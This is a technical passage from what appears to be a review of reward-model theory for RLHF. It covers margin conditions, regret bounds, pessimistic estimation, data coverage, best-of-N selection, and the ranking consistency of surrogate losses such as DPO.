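Searching for a large gap also made the problem much simpler. Rewards are linear in the prompt's features, which are spread evenly over a five-dimensional cube. If different parts of the cube had different best responses, some of the 20,000 prompts would almost certainly lie near a boundary and have gaps well below 0.27. The same response is therefore almost certainly best for every prompt. The simulation shows that greedy alignment quickly finds that response, but not how quickly a model learns to choose different responses for different prompts. Kang also doesn't plot KL-regularised regret for the same runs, which would have shown directly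 whether the top response settles before the whole distribution does.

### Which rewards have a margin

Kang's margin condition applies to every reward in the class, not only to the true one. Suppose one reward in the class puts A first at some prompt, another puts B first, and we can gradually turn one into the other without leaving the class. At some point, two responses must tie for first place, which the condition forbids. The condition therefore usually fails for classes with continuously varying parameters, which include most linear models and neural networks. If it does hold for such a class, every reward in the class has the same best response at practically every prompt, so there is nothing left to learn. Kang notes that the simulated class violates the condition because it includes the reward with all weights equal to zero, under which all six responses tie.

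A small change to the proof avoids this problem by requiring a hard margin only for the true reward and letting the fit be any reward in a compact class. A fit that is wrong on more than a negligible share of prompts must have a score error of at least half the margin. Rewards with errors that large form a compact set and each has positive excess loss, so the smallest excess loss in that set is positive and the rest of the proof still works. The exponential rate therefore holds for ordinary continuous classes, including the simulated one, as long as the true reward has no near-ties.

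Even that condition is unrealistic for language models. A model that can write a good answer can usually also write a version with a different comma or a synonym, which has almost the same reward. Kang argues that the margin should separate responses whose differences matter to people, since users cannot reliably notice very small differences. That is a good reason to ignore small losses, but not to assume, as the theorem does, that no supported response has a reward close to that of the best one.

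A tolerance δ, like the indifference zone in ranking and selection, suits near-duplicate responses better than a margin condition. The greedy choice can lose more than δ at a prompt only if some score there is off by more than δ/2. If the reward class is compact and contains the true reward, then for any fixed δ, the probability that errors this large affect more than a negligible share of prompts falls exponentially with n, even without a margin condition. Average regret is then at most δ plus an exponentially small term. The rate slows as δ shrinks, so this does not imply that regret itself falls exponentially to zero.

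Kang also proves a version for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. This version scores each response by how often it would beat responses from a KL-regularised equilibrium policy. If the learner has a finite list of M candidate preference functions, the chance that its top choice is suboptimal after t rounds is at most (M − 1)e^(−kt), for some positive k. No margin condition is needed, because a finite list allows only finitely many mistakes.

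### How near-ties change the comparison

The exponent κ determines which measure improves faster when the margin condition is weaker than a hard margin but not absent. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, the greedy choice typically has regret of order n^(−(1+κ)/2), the rate Hu and colleagues found for estimating costs first. The table compares this with KL-regularised regret at a fixed η, omitting constants and extra logarithmic factors.

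| Gaps | Greedy choice, after n comparisons | Greedy choice, total over T rounds | KL-regularised policy, after n comparisons | KL-regularised policy, total over T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin condition | n^(−1/2) | √T | n^(−1) | log T |
| κ = 1 | n^(−1) | log T | n^(−1) | log T |
| κ = 3 | n^(−2) | bounded | n^(−1) | log T |
| Hard margin | e^(−cn) | bounded | n^(−1) | log T |

Kang concludes that identifying the best response is substantially easier than recovering the full policy, but in these guarantees that is true only when κ is above 1. Smooth rewards usually limit κ to 1 when the best response depends on the prompt, and the greedy choice then has no rate advantage. A bounded total does not require a hard margin, since any κ above 1 is enough.

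The constant c in the last row also depends on how often the important responses appear in the data. If the reference model produces the best response once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.2% of random pairs include it. If a fit is wrong only about this response, its excess loss is proportional to that share, and c in Kang's bound is proportional to the square of the excess loss. Making the best response ten times rarer can therefore multiply the number of comparisons the bound requires by 100.

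## Low average error with the wrong response on top: uneven data and best-of-N

A reward model learns most about the responses that appear often in its training data, but the greedy choice may be a rare one. An error on a rare response barely affects the average error, and more data of the same kind may not correct it. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which the average error goes to zero as the data grow, while the expected regret of the greedy choice stays constant.

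### One unlucky label

The true reward in the example is a weighted sum of two features, with weights −1 and 0.1. A third feature, which is zero for all four responses, is there only to make the weights sum to zero. The length of the weight vector cannot exceed 2. Labellers make n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between A and B and one is between B and C. They never see D, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
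|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine the second weight accurately. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. C is better by 1, but B wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If B wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so the fitted weight is as large as the limit allows, about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy choice is then A, whose true reward is 1 below D's, so the expected regret is about 0.27 for large n. More comparisons of A and B do not reduce it. The published theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1.

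The fit looks accurate on the data. Zhu and colleagues average the squared error in the estimated reward difference over the compared pairs. The first weight is off by 2.36, but it affects only one of the n pairs, so it adds 5.6/n to this average. They prove that, for any linear reward with d features, the average under maximum likelihood is at most of order d/n with high probability.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

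Their remedy is a pessimistic estimator, which scores each response by a lower confidence limit on its reward. Let φ(y) be the features of response y, v the features of a reference response, and Σ the average of xxᵀ over the data, where x is the difference in features between the two compared responses. The pessimistic score is

θ̂ᵀ(φ(y) − v) − c √((φ(y) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(y) − v) / n),

where θ̂ contains the fitted weights and c depends on d, the range of the rewards and the desired confidence. The penalty is small when many comparisons bear on the difference between y and the reference response. If Σ has no inverse, the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. With many prompts, it applies the penalty to the average features of a whole policy.

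If C is the reference response in the example, it scores exactly 0. A valid lower limit cannot exceed the true reward, so A scores at most −0.9 and B at most −1, and the method chooses between C and D. The features of D minus those of C equal the features of A minus those of B, so the data cover this difference well even though nobody has ever judged D. D's penalty therefore shrinks as 1/√n. The method picks C and loses 0.1 in reward until the penalty falls below D's estimated advantage of about 0.1, and then it picks D.

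The general proof splits the regret into the same three brackets as in the first section, with the lower limit r̲ in place of r̂ and all rewards measured relative to the reference response. The third bracket, r̲(ŷ) − r*(ŷ), cannot be positive because r̲ is a lower limit. The regret is therefore at most the first bracket, r*(y*) − r̲(y*), which is at most twice the penalty on the best response. This means that pessimism only requires data that cover the best response, whereas for an ordinary greedy choice the third bracket must also be small, so the data must also cover every response that might receive a high score by mistake.

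Let Λ be the square-root term in the best response's penalty, without the division by n. The regret is then of order Λ√(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate. The upper bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The choice of reference response matters because comparisons may cover a difference in features without covering the features themselves. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

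This estimator needs fixed features and a linear reward, so it does not directly apply to a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty used for InstructGPT as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Later work found that pessimism is not always needed. Wu and colleagues showed that it is unnecessary when developers keep collecting comparisons from a KL-regularised policy, and choosing the pairs carefully can also make it unnecessary for a fixed dataset. Where pessimism is still needed, a KL penalty may not provide enough of it.

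### Coverage as a comparison graph

When there is one prompt and every response has its own score, coverage has a simple picture. Draw a point for each response and connect two points if labellers have compared them, with a weight equal to that pair's share of all comparisons. Luo and colleagues measure how well this graph holds together by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. It is the largest number for which

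Σ share(i, j) · (wᵢ − wⱼ)² ≥ λ₂ Σ wᵢ²

for all errors w that sum to zero. The first sum runs over pairs and the second over responses. The left-hand side is the data-weighted error, and the sum on the right is the reward error ε² at that prompt. Reward error is thus at most the data-weighted error divided by λ₂. The matrix Σ in the pessimistic score is the same Laplacian when each response has one feature of its own.

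Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses. Labellers compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 t times each, but 3 with 4 only once, making n = 2t + 1 comparisons. For large n, 1/λ₂ is about 3n/4. (The paper gives twice this figure, but the growth with n is the same.) Reward error can therefore stay constant even if the data-weighted error falls as 1/n.

Suppose that n = 1,001, that response 4 is truly better than response 3 by 1, and that the fit limits reward differences to 4. With probability 27%, the single label favours response 3, and the fit then gives response 4 a reward 4 lower than response 3's. Even if the other three rewards are exactly right, the reward error is about 19. But on new pairs drawn in the same proportions, the mistake raises the average logistic loss by only 0.0024, so a developer who checked the model on such pairs would hardly notice it, even though the greedy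 choice is wrong if response 4 is the best of the four.

The shape of the graph matters even when every response appears often. For 100 responses, comparing all pairs equally gives 1/λ₂ ≈ 50, the lowest possible value. Comparing one response with each of the others (a star) gives 99. Arranging the responses in a line and comparing only neighbours gives about 100,000, because small errors in neighbouring differences can add up along the line.

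In typical language-model data, this graph consists of separate pairs, so λ₂ is zero and only shared features can link the responses, as they did for response D.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can often generate far more responses than they can afford to label, so they can choose pairs that improve coverage. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this before collecting any labels, again for a linear reward with known features. Their method chooses how often to label each available pair to minimise the largest value of bᵀΣ⁻¹b over all feature differences b in the pool. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this minimum is at most d, however large the pool is. After T labels, the uncertainty about any one difference therefore contributes a factor of about √(d/T) to the regret, which is multiplied by a factor of about √d from estimation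 error. The ordinary greedy choice then has regret of order d/√T, up to logarithms, even on the worst prompt in the pool.

This kind of selection does not favour good responses. Two excellent responses with nearly identical features make an uninformative pair, and a comparison involving a bad response may be more informative. Scheid and colleagues judge the result by regret instead of by the chance of finding the best response, because the gap between two responses can be arbitrarily small. They prove a lower bound of the same order, d/√T, but the constants in the upper bound are large. With 16 features, the upper bound on expected regret falls below 2, the largest regret their assumptions allow, only after about a million labels.

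The method also needs the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary chooses them, Scheid and colleagues show that no method can guarantee that regret goes to zero.

Another common way to build preference data is to generate N responses, mark the best as "chosen", and mark either the worst or a random other one as "rejected". Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that N has two opposing effects. They analyse an idealised version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward preserves the true order, and the differences between responses' rewards grow roughly in proportion to N, so a given estimation error reverses fewer pairs. But a large N also concentrates the comparisons on the very best responses, so mediocre responses are rarely compared with each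 other and their relative order becomes hard to learn.

Simulations by Pukdee and colleagues show both effects. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. With real prompts and responses from a Llama model, a larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but a smaller N never gave higher accuracy at the same number of pairs. Still, 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and required half as many generated responses. The test pairs in this experiment were not spread evenly over all responses, which may explain why coverage mattered less.

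### Low test error with high regret

In a summary of their ICML paper, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when low test error guarantees low regret, whichever reward model produced it. They measure error as the average absolute difference between r̂ and r*, divided by the range of the true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is "safe" for an error ε and a regret L if every model with error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. Otherwise, there is an "error-regret mismatch".

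Any distribution that gives every prompt and response nonzero probability is safe for a small enough ε, but the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest prompt-response pair. For a single prompt whose rarest response has probability one in a million, the theorem guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the error is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Fluri and colleagues prove that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

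For a fixed ε, however, keeping the average error below ε may not prevent high regret. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L and the data give the responses it uses a total probability below ε. A reward model can then give these responses the highest scores and be exact everywhere else. Its average error stays below ε, but optimising it leads to the bad policy. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could answer such a request in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some of these styles will be rare in the training data. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no responses, no data distribution is safe, because the data cannot give all of them enough probability.

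These results concern the worst model within the error limit, which training may never produce. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and call their results weak evidence about current methods. The concern is more concrete in the four-response example, where ordinary maximum likelihood produces the harmful fit in 27% of datasets.

Regularisation does not guarantee low regret. Fluri and colleagues show that the regularised policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the regularised objective. But they also prove that when every prompt has a low-reward response that the reference model gives rarely enough, RLHF with a KL penalty can have high regret even though the reward model accurately predicts preferences on pairs drawn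 from the reference model.

The formula for the KL-regularised policy shows how this happens. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response with probability one in a million, and all other responses have a score of 0. With η = 1, the new policy gives the bad response half the time if its score is 13.8, because e^13.8 is about a million. Only about two random pairs in a million contain it, so scoring it wrongly hardly affects test accuracy. If the scores had to lie between 0 and 1, the policy would give the bad response at most 2.7 times in a million. A KL penalty therefore protects against a rare bad response only if η times the range of the scores is well below log(1/q), where q is the response's probability under the reference model.

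### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scored of N drafts, so it is closer to a greedy choice and depends only on the order of the scores. High pairwise accuracy still does not guarantee a good selection, because each extra draft is another chance to draw a response that the reward model overrates.

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are bad, with a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them above all others. The good responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these correctly. It misorders a random pair only when exactly one of the two is bad, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-N returns a bad response whenever at least one of its N samples is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

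| Drafts N | Chance of returning a bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The average reward first rises, because the best of the good responses improves with more drafts, and then collapses. Pairwise accuracy gives a guarantee that weakens quickly as N grows. If the model misorders a random pair with probability q, then N drafts contain qN(N − 1)/2 misordered pairs on average, and the chance of picking the wrong draft is at most this number. With this bound, guaranteeing the right choice 99% of the time at N = 16 requires a pairwise accuracy of 99.992%.

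Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive bounds for this trade-off at a single prompt. They use the mean squared error over responses from the reference model, written ε_ref² here. They compare best-of-N with some better policy π and measure coverage by

C = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π.

If π picks at random from the best 1% of the reference model's responses, C is 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N relative to π is at most

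C/N + √(N ε_ref²).

The first term covers the risk that none of the N drafts is good enough, and the second comes from errors in the scores. Best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference model does, so the mean squared error over the returned responses is at most N ε_ref². In the example, ε_ref² is 0.01 and the second term reaches 1 at N = 100, so the guarantee is useless by then.

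The best N is about (C/ε_ref)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (C ε_ref²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, best-of-N cannot do better than ε_ref^(2/3) for any N. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √(C ε_ref²)/4, which leaves open the possibility that another method does better than best-of-N. With C = 10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the best-of-N bound is about 0.10 at N = 100, compared with about 0.03 for √(C ε_ref²).

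The difference disappears under a stricter form of coverage. Let C∞ be the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all responses y. Best-of-N then has regret of order √(C∞ ε_ref²), up to a logarithmic factor, if N is slightly larger than C∞. But C∞ can be much larger than C. If π gives some response with probability one in a million, and this is a million times the reference model's probability, that response adds only 1 to C but raises C∞ to at least a million.

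### A remedy that does not worsen with more drafts

In best-of-N, a larger N makes good drafts more likely but also gives the reward model more influence. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, η(r̂(y) − λ)),

where η controls the influence of the scores and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The method first draws N responses to estimate λ. It then goes through responses from the reference model one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts.

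This policy maximises the average score minus a χ² penalty of (C_π − 1)/(2η), where C_π is the new policy's coverage number. The average error under a policy is at most √(C_π ε_ref²), so keeping C_π small limits the harm from rare, overrated responses. The sampling weight grows only linearly with the score, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a KL-regularised policy can miss the best possible guarantee for every choice of η.

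For the new method, the regret is at most of order

√(C ε_ref²) + C/η + η ε_ref².

Choosing η = √C/ε_ref makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound up to a constant. The number of draws has to be at least about η, but drawing more does not weaken the guarantee. Developers do not know C or ε_ref, so they have to tune η.

In the example with 1% bad responses, setting λ to 0.8 corresponds to η ≈ 46. The method then accepts about one response in nine and returns a bad one 9% of the time. Its average reward is 0.85, whether it is allowed to draw 1,000 responses or 100,000. Best-of-N with the best choice of N and the best KL-regularised policy both average 0.82, so most of the method's benefit here is protection against choosing N badly.

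Huang and colleagues test the method on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). They generate 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly draw subsets from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini. Each cell gives the result for best-of-N at N = 8,192 on the left and for the new method on the right.

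| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made answers worse than the base model's on two of the three tasks, and the new method removed most or all of that loss. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other two tasks. The comparison also favours the new method, because the table shows the new method at its best η but best-of-N at a fixed, very large N.

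Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because each answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. The best policy can then choose among the right answers in proportion to how often the reference model gives them. This makes C and C∞ equal, and best-of-N is already close to optimal if N is well chosen. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whether a whole proof is correct, but did not test this.

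## Training a reward model for order alone

Best-of-N sampling and the greedy choice use only the order of a reward model's scores. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only has to match the true reward up to an increasing transformation, so developers can do without the Bradley–Terry model. This suggests that order is easier to learn than accurate rewards. But Mohri and Zhong (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that the usual training losses do not guarantee the right order, even if the model could represent it, so order may be harder to learn than developers assume. How far each argument holds depends on how labellers behave when two responses are almost equally good.

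### Agreement with noisy labels

Sun and colleagues want a reward model to be order-consistent across prompts as well as within them, which is more than is necessary for greedy choice. Since nobody observes the true order, they propose training the model so that its order matches the labellers' choices as often as possible. They assume that a labeller picks the better response with a probability between 50% and 100% that rises with the reward difference. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption.

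Their main proposition links a model's agreement with the labels to its agreement with the true order. Suppose the model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that labellers are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. The model then orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of all pairs correctly.

These conditions are demanding. For a model that agrees with 99% of labels, the best choice is ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. Labellers must then be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every pair, and the proposition still guarantees the right order on only 60% of pairs, minus κ. If the model disagrees with more than 6.25% of labels, the proposition guarantees nothing. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, between 5% and 38% of labels are wrong.

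A simpler argument gives the stronger result that a model that agrees with 99% of new labels orders at least 98% of pairs correctly. When the model orders a pair wrongly, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. It disagrees with 1% of labels, and at most another 1% are wrong, because no model can predict labelling mistakes and so even the best model disagrees with labels at least as often as they are wrong.

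For noisier labels, the useful measure is how far agreement falls below its maximum. If labellers are right with probability p on some pair, ordering that pair wrongly lowers the expected agreement by 2p − 1. Suppose p is 75% on every pair. No model can agree with more than 75% of labels, and a model that agrees with 74% orders only 2% of pairs wrongly. Maximising agreement thus leads to the right order however noisy the labels are, as long as labellers are right more than half the time on every pair. Near a tie, however, 2p − 1 is close to zero, so a model can order many near-ties wrongly and lose almost no agreement. Similarly, a model can make many selection errors between nearly equal responses and incur little regret.

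### A classifier instead of Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues instead propose splitting each comparison into two examples, a response that won and a response that lost. A classifier learns to predict whether a response won, using the embedding of the prompt and response, and its log-odds serve as the reward. This method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that scores both responses and takes the difference.

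The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues prove that the log-odds of this chance are at least the true reward minus a constant. If all responses to a prompt face the same pool of opponents, a better response is more likely to win, so ranking by this chance gives the correct order. The bound alone does not establish this order because it is one-sided. If labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, the order need not hold across prompts, because a good response among excellent ones may win less often than a poor response among terrible ones. This does not affect the greedy choice, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

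The method can fail when the choice of opponent depends on the response. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and labellers nearly always compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The second response wins 27% of its comparisons and the third wins 73%, so the classifier ranks the third above the second. A Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the opponents, so it would rank these two responses correctly given enough comparisons between the two pairs.

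### Twelve thousand simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier made of decision trees. Responses came from three base language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets. An existing "golden" reward model stood in for the true reward and produced labels that were correct with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward difference and β sets the labellers' reliability. The experiments used six values of β, four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, three ways of pairing responses and five random seeds, for more than 12,000 runs in total.

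For each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, the learned reward picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden model scored its choice. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as labels became noisier. With β = 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

The simulated labels follow a Bradley–Terry curve exactly, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods behave with limited, noisy data, not from a better model of how people choose. Every run used its method's default configuration, so tuning might change the result. The test also measures only selection, so it does not cover uses that depend on the size of the scores.

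The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes labelling errors common. If their rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, labels are right 67.5% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises label accuracy to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues prove that random pairs from different prompts get more accurate labels on average if rewards have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape at every prompt.

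Reward models trained on pairs of responses to different prompts selected better responses. The improvement was large when the same-prompt pairs used for comparison consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and small when they consisted of the best and the worst. Randomly drawn pairs resembled the first case. But the golden model can compare answers to unrelated prompts because it gives each answer a number. If it learned from same-prompt comparisons, those numbers include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. People may also find it hard to compare such answers, for example a poem and a tax calculation.

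### Why developers train on a substitute

Developers minimise a smooth surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the parameters.

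Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out in 2006 which convex surrogates lead to the right decision in two-class problems. If a share p of people prefer A, and the model scores A above B by u, the expected loss is

p Φ(u) + (1 − p) Φ(−u).

The expected loss has slope (2p − 1) Φ′(0) at u = 0. If Φ slopes downwards at zero and p is above one half, raising u above zero lowers the expected loss, so the minimum lies on the correct side. A loss with this property, such as the logistic loss, is called calibrated.

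Ranking is harder because each response has only one score for all its comparisons. Mohri and Zhong cite Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) among those who found that consistent ranking is difficult without strong assumptions. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. The majority order is A, B, C. If labellers compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their total wins and puts B first, because B wins 69.5% of its comparisons and A only 60%. The classifier makes the same mistake. Maximising agreement directly would give the majority order, which agrees with 73% of labels, compared with 66% for the order B, A, C.

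This cannot happen if labellers' accuracy rises with the reward difference. The better of two responses is then more likely than the worse one to beat any given opponent. If a fit gave the worse response the higher score, swapping the two scores would lower the loss. So when every response has its own score and labellers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses correctly even if the true choice probabilities follow a different curve than the one it assumes. Bradley–Terry may still be unnecessary for learning the order, as Sun and colleagues say.

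### A pair the model can barely separate

Classical calibration results assume that the model can represent any function. Mohri and Zhong consider a restricted class, such as a family of neural networks. They look for an upper bound on the excess ranking error in terms of the excess loss, where "excess" means the amount above the best model in the class. The bound should go to zero as the excess loss does, and hold for every model in the class and every data distribution.

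They prove that no such guarantee exists if the class meets three conditions. First, for every pair of responses, some model in the class orders the pair correctly. Second, the class includes the model that scores everything zero. Third, for any ε > 0, there is a pair whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. They call the third condition equicontinuity, but note that their definition is not the standard one.

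The proof uses data that contain only one such pair, on which everyone prefers the same response. A model that scores everything zero ties the two responses, which the proof counts as an error, so its ranking error is 100%. Its logistic loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best model in the class separates the two scores by less than ε, so its loss is at least 0.693 − ε/2. The zero model's excess loss is therefore at most ε/2, or 0.005 for ε = 0.01, and goes to zero as ε shrinks, while its excess ranking error stays at 100%.

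The result is narrower than the abstract's claim that ranking error can remain high even when training brings the surrogate loss to zero. The loss in the example is 0.693, which is what a model gets by assigning equal scores to everything. Only the excess loss over the best model in the class is small, because even that model does badly. Every wrongly ordered pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so a model with an average loss of 0.1 orders at most 14% of pairs wrongly.

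For any one pair, the model with the lowest loss orders the responses correctly, and so does any model whose loss is close enough to the minimum. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for all pairs at once. Similarly, no fixed number of comparisons is enough to choose between two responses at every possible gap.

The third condition also limits which networks the theorem covers. If multiplying a model's scores by any positive number gives another model in the class, then any pair that one model separates can be separated by any amount, so the class cannot satisfy the first and third conditions together. The theorem therefore applies to networks with bounded weights, but not to the freely scalable models that Mohri and Zhong assume in some of their positive results.

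### What changes under Bradley–Terry

In the counterexample, the model gives nearly equal scores to two responses, although people always prefer the same one. This cannot happen if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward. If every model in the class scores two responses within 0.01 of each other, then so does the true reward, and people are almost evenly split between them.

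| Scores at most 0.01 apart | Everyone prefers the same response | Bradley–Terry with a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring the better response | 100% | 50.25% |
| Excess loss of equal scores | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| Extra disagreement with labels from the wrong order | 100 points | 0.5 points |

Mohri and Zhong show that, under these assumptions, the lowest loss in the class equals the lowest loss of any function. They do not apply this equality to their negative result, but it removes the problem. The square-root bound of Wills and colleagues then limits the extra disagreement with labels. In the last column of the table, the limit is exactly 0.5 points.

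Weighting mistakes by the reward they lose leads to a similar conclusion. When a prompt has two responses whose true rewards differ by u, choosing the worse one loses u and adds about u²/8 to the excess loss if u is small. If gaps never exceed 4, regret is at most about 5.2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.0001 limits regret to about 0.052. The model may still choose the worse response in many near-ties.

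The counterexample describes a real problem when the true reward is outside the class. A correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit may have almost the same embedding, yet nearly everyone who checks them will prefer the correct one. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference that strong implies a large reward gap, so choosing the wrong copy loses a lot of reward. The remedy is a model that can distinguish the two responses.

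### Keeping the scores apart

Mohri and Zhong propose a score margin γ instead. The gap in true rewards is a fact about the responses, while γ is a choice that developers make in training. Suppose every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, and for each pair and each order some model separates them by exactly γ. For the loss log(1 + e^(−βu)) used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), they prove that

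excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / (βγ).

If a share p > ½ prefers A in a pair, a model that orders the pair wrongly has an expected loss of at least p Φ(−γ) + (1 − p) Φ(γ). A model that orders it correctly with a separation of γ has an expected loss of p Φ(γ) + (1 − p) Φ(−γ). The difference is (2p − 1)(Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)), which equals (2p − 1)βγ for this loss. The excess ranking error at that pair is 2p − 1, so dividing by βγ gives the bound. With β = γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 limits the excess ranking error to 1%, whereas the square-root bound allows up to 14%.

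Like Kang's requirement that every reward in a class have a margin, this condition rules out almost every useful neural network, because a score difference that changes sign gradually must pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the bound covers only models with fixed preferences or sudden jumps, such as decision trees.

A guarantee does hold for ordinary networks when the set of pairs is finite and the labels are certain and don't contradict each other. If some model orders every pair correctly and developers can scale up its scores, its loss approaches zero as they do so. Any model whose loss is close enough to zero makes no ranking errors on those pairs. With 1,000 equally weighted pairs, one mistake adds at least 0.0007 to the average loss, so a model with a lower loss has ordered every pair correctly.

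But this order is the one given by the labels. With one label per pair, the labels never contradict each other, even when many are wrong, and a network that fits them all also learns the mistakes. The result does not cover pairs outside the finite set.

For general use, Mohri and Zhong replace the requirement on the class with a margin in the loss, Φ(u − γ), which penalises a correctly ordered pair if its scores are too close. Their bound divides the excess loss by Φ(−γ) and adds a term for the model's inability to achieve the margin. This does not repair the counterexample, because for the model that scores everything zero, the two terms add up to 1 whatever γ is, and the bound still allows an error of 100%. Mohri and Zhong call a margin necessary for consistency, but their theorems do not establish this, and under Bradley–Terry with the true reward in the class, the ordinary logistic loss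 is already consistent.

A fixed margin mainly changes the size of the scores. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data on two responses, β = 1 and γ = 1, the fitted difference is 0.19 for a true gap of 0.1, 1.65 for a gap of 1, and 4.98 for a gap of 4. Small gaps nearly double and large ones grow by about 1, but the order stays the same. By the swapping argument, the order also stays the same for any number of responses if each has its own score and comparisons are evenly spread.

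### A margin that depends on the responses

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong therefore propose structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which sets the margin to τ times a measure of how different the responses are, such as the distance between their embeddings, so paraphrases get a margin close to zero.

Distance between texts is only a rough substitute for the gap in true rewards. The counterexample requires two responses that the model can barely separate, such as a correct calculation and a miscopied version of it. If their embeddings are also similar, SA-DPO sets its weakest requirement for this pair.

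The first SA-DPO experiment used 100 pairs of near-identical responses. SA-DPO separated these responses much further than standard DPO did, with a score difference of about 6.3 compared with 1.7. Its final loss was also lower, at 0.003 compared with 0.17. The paper presents the lower loss as evidence that SA-DPO requires less separation between synonyms, but standard DPO has no margin to relax, and subtracting a positive margin increases the loss at given scores.

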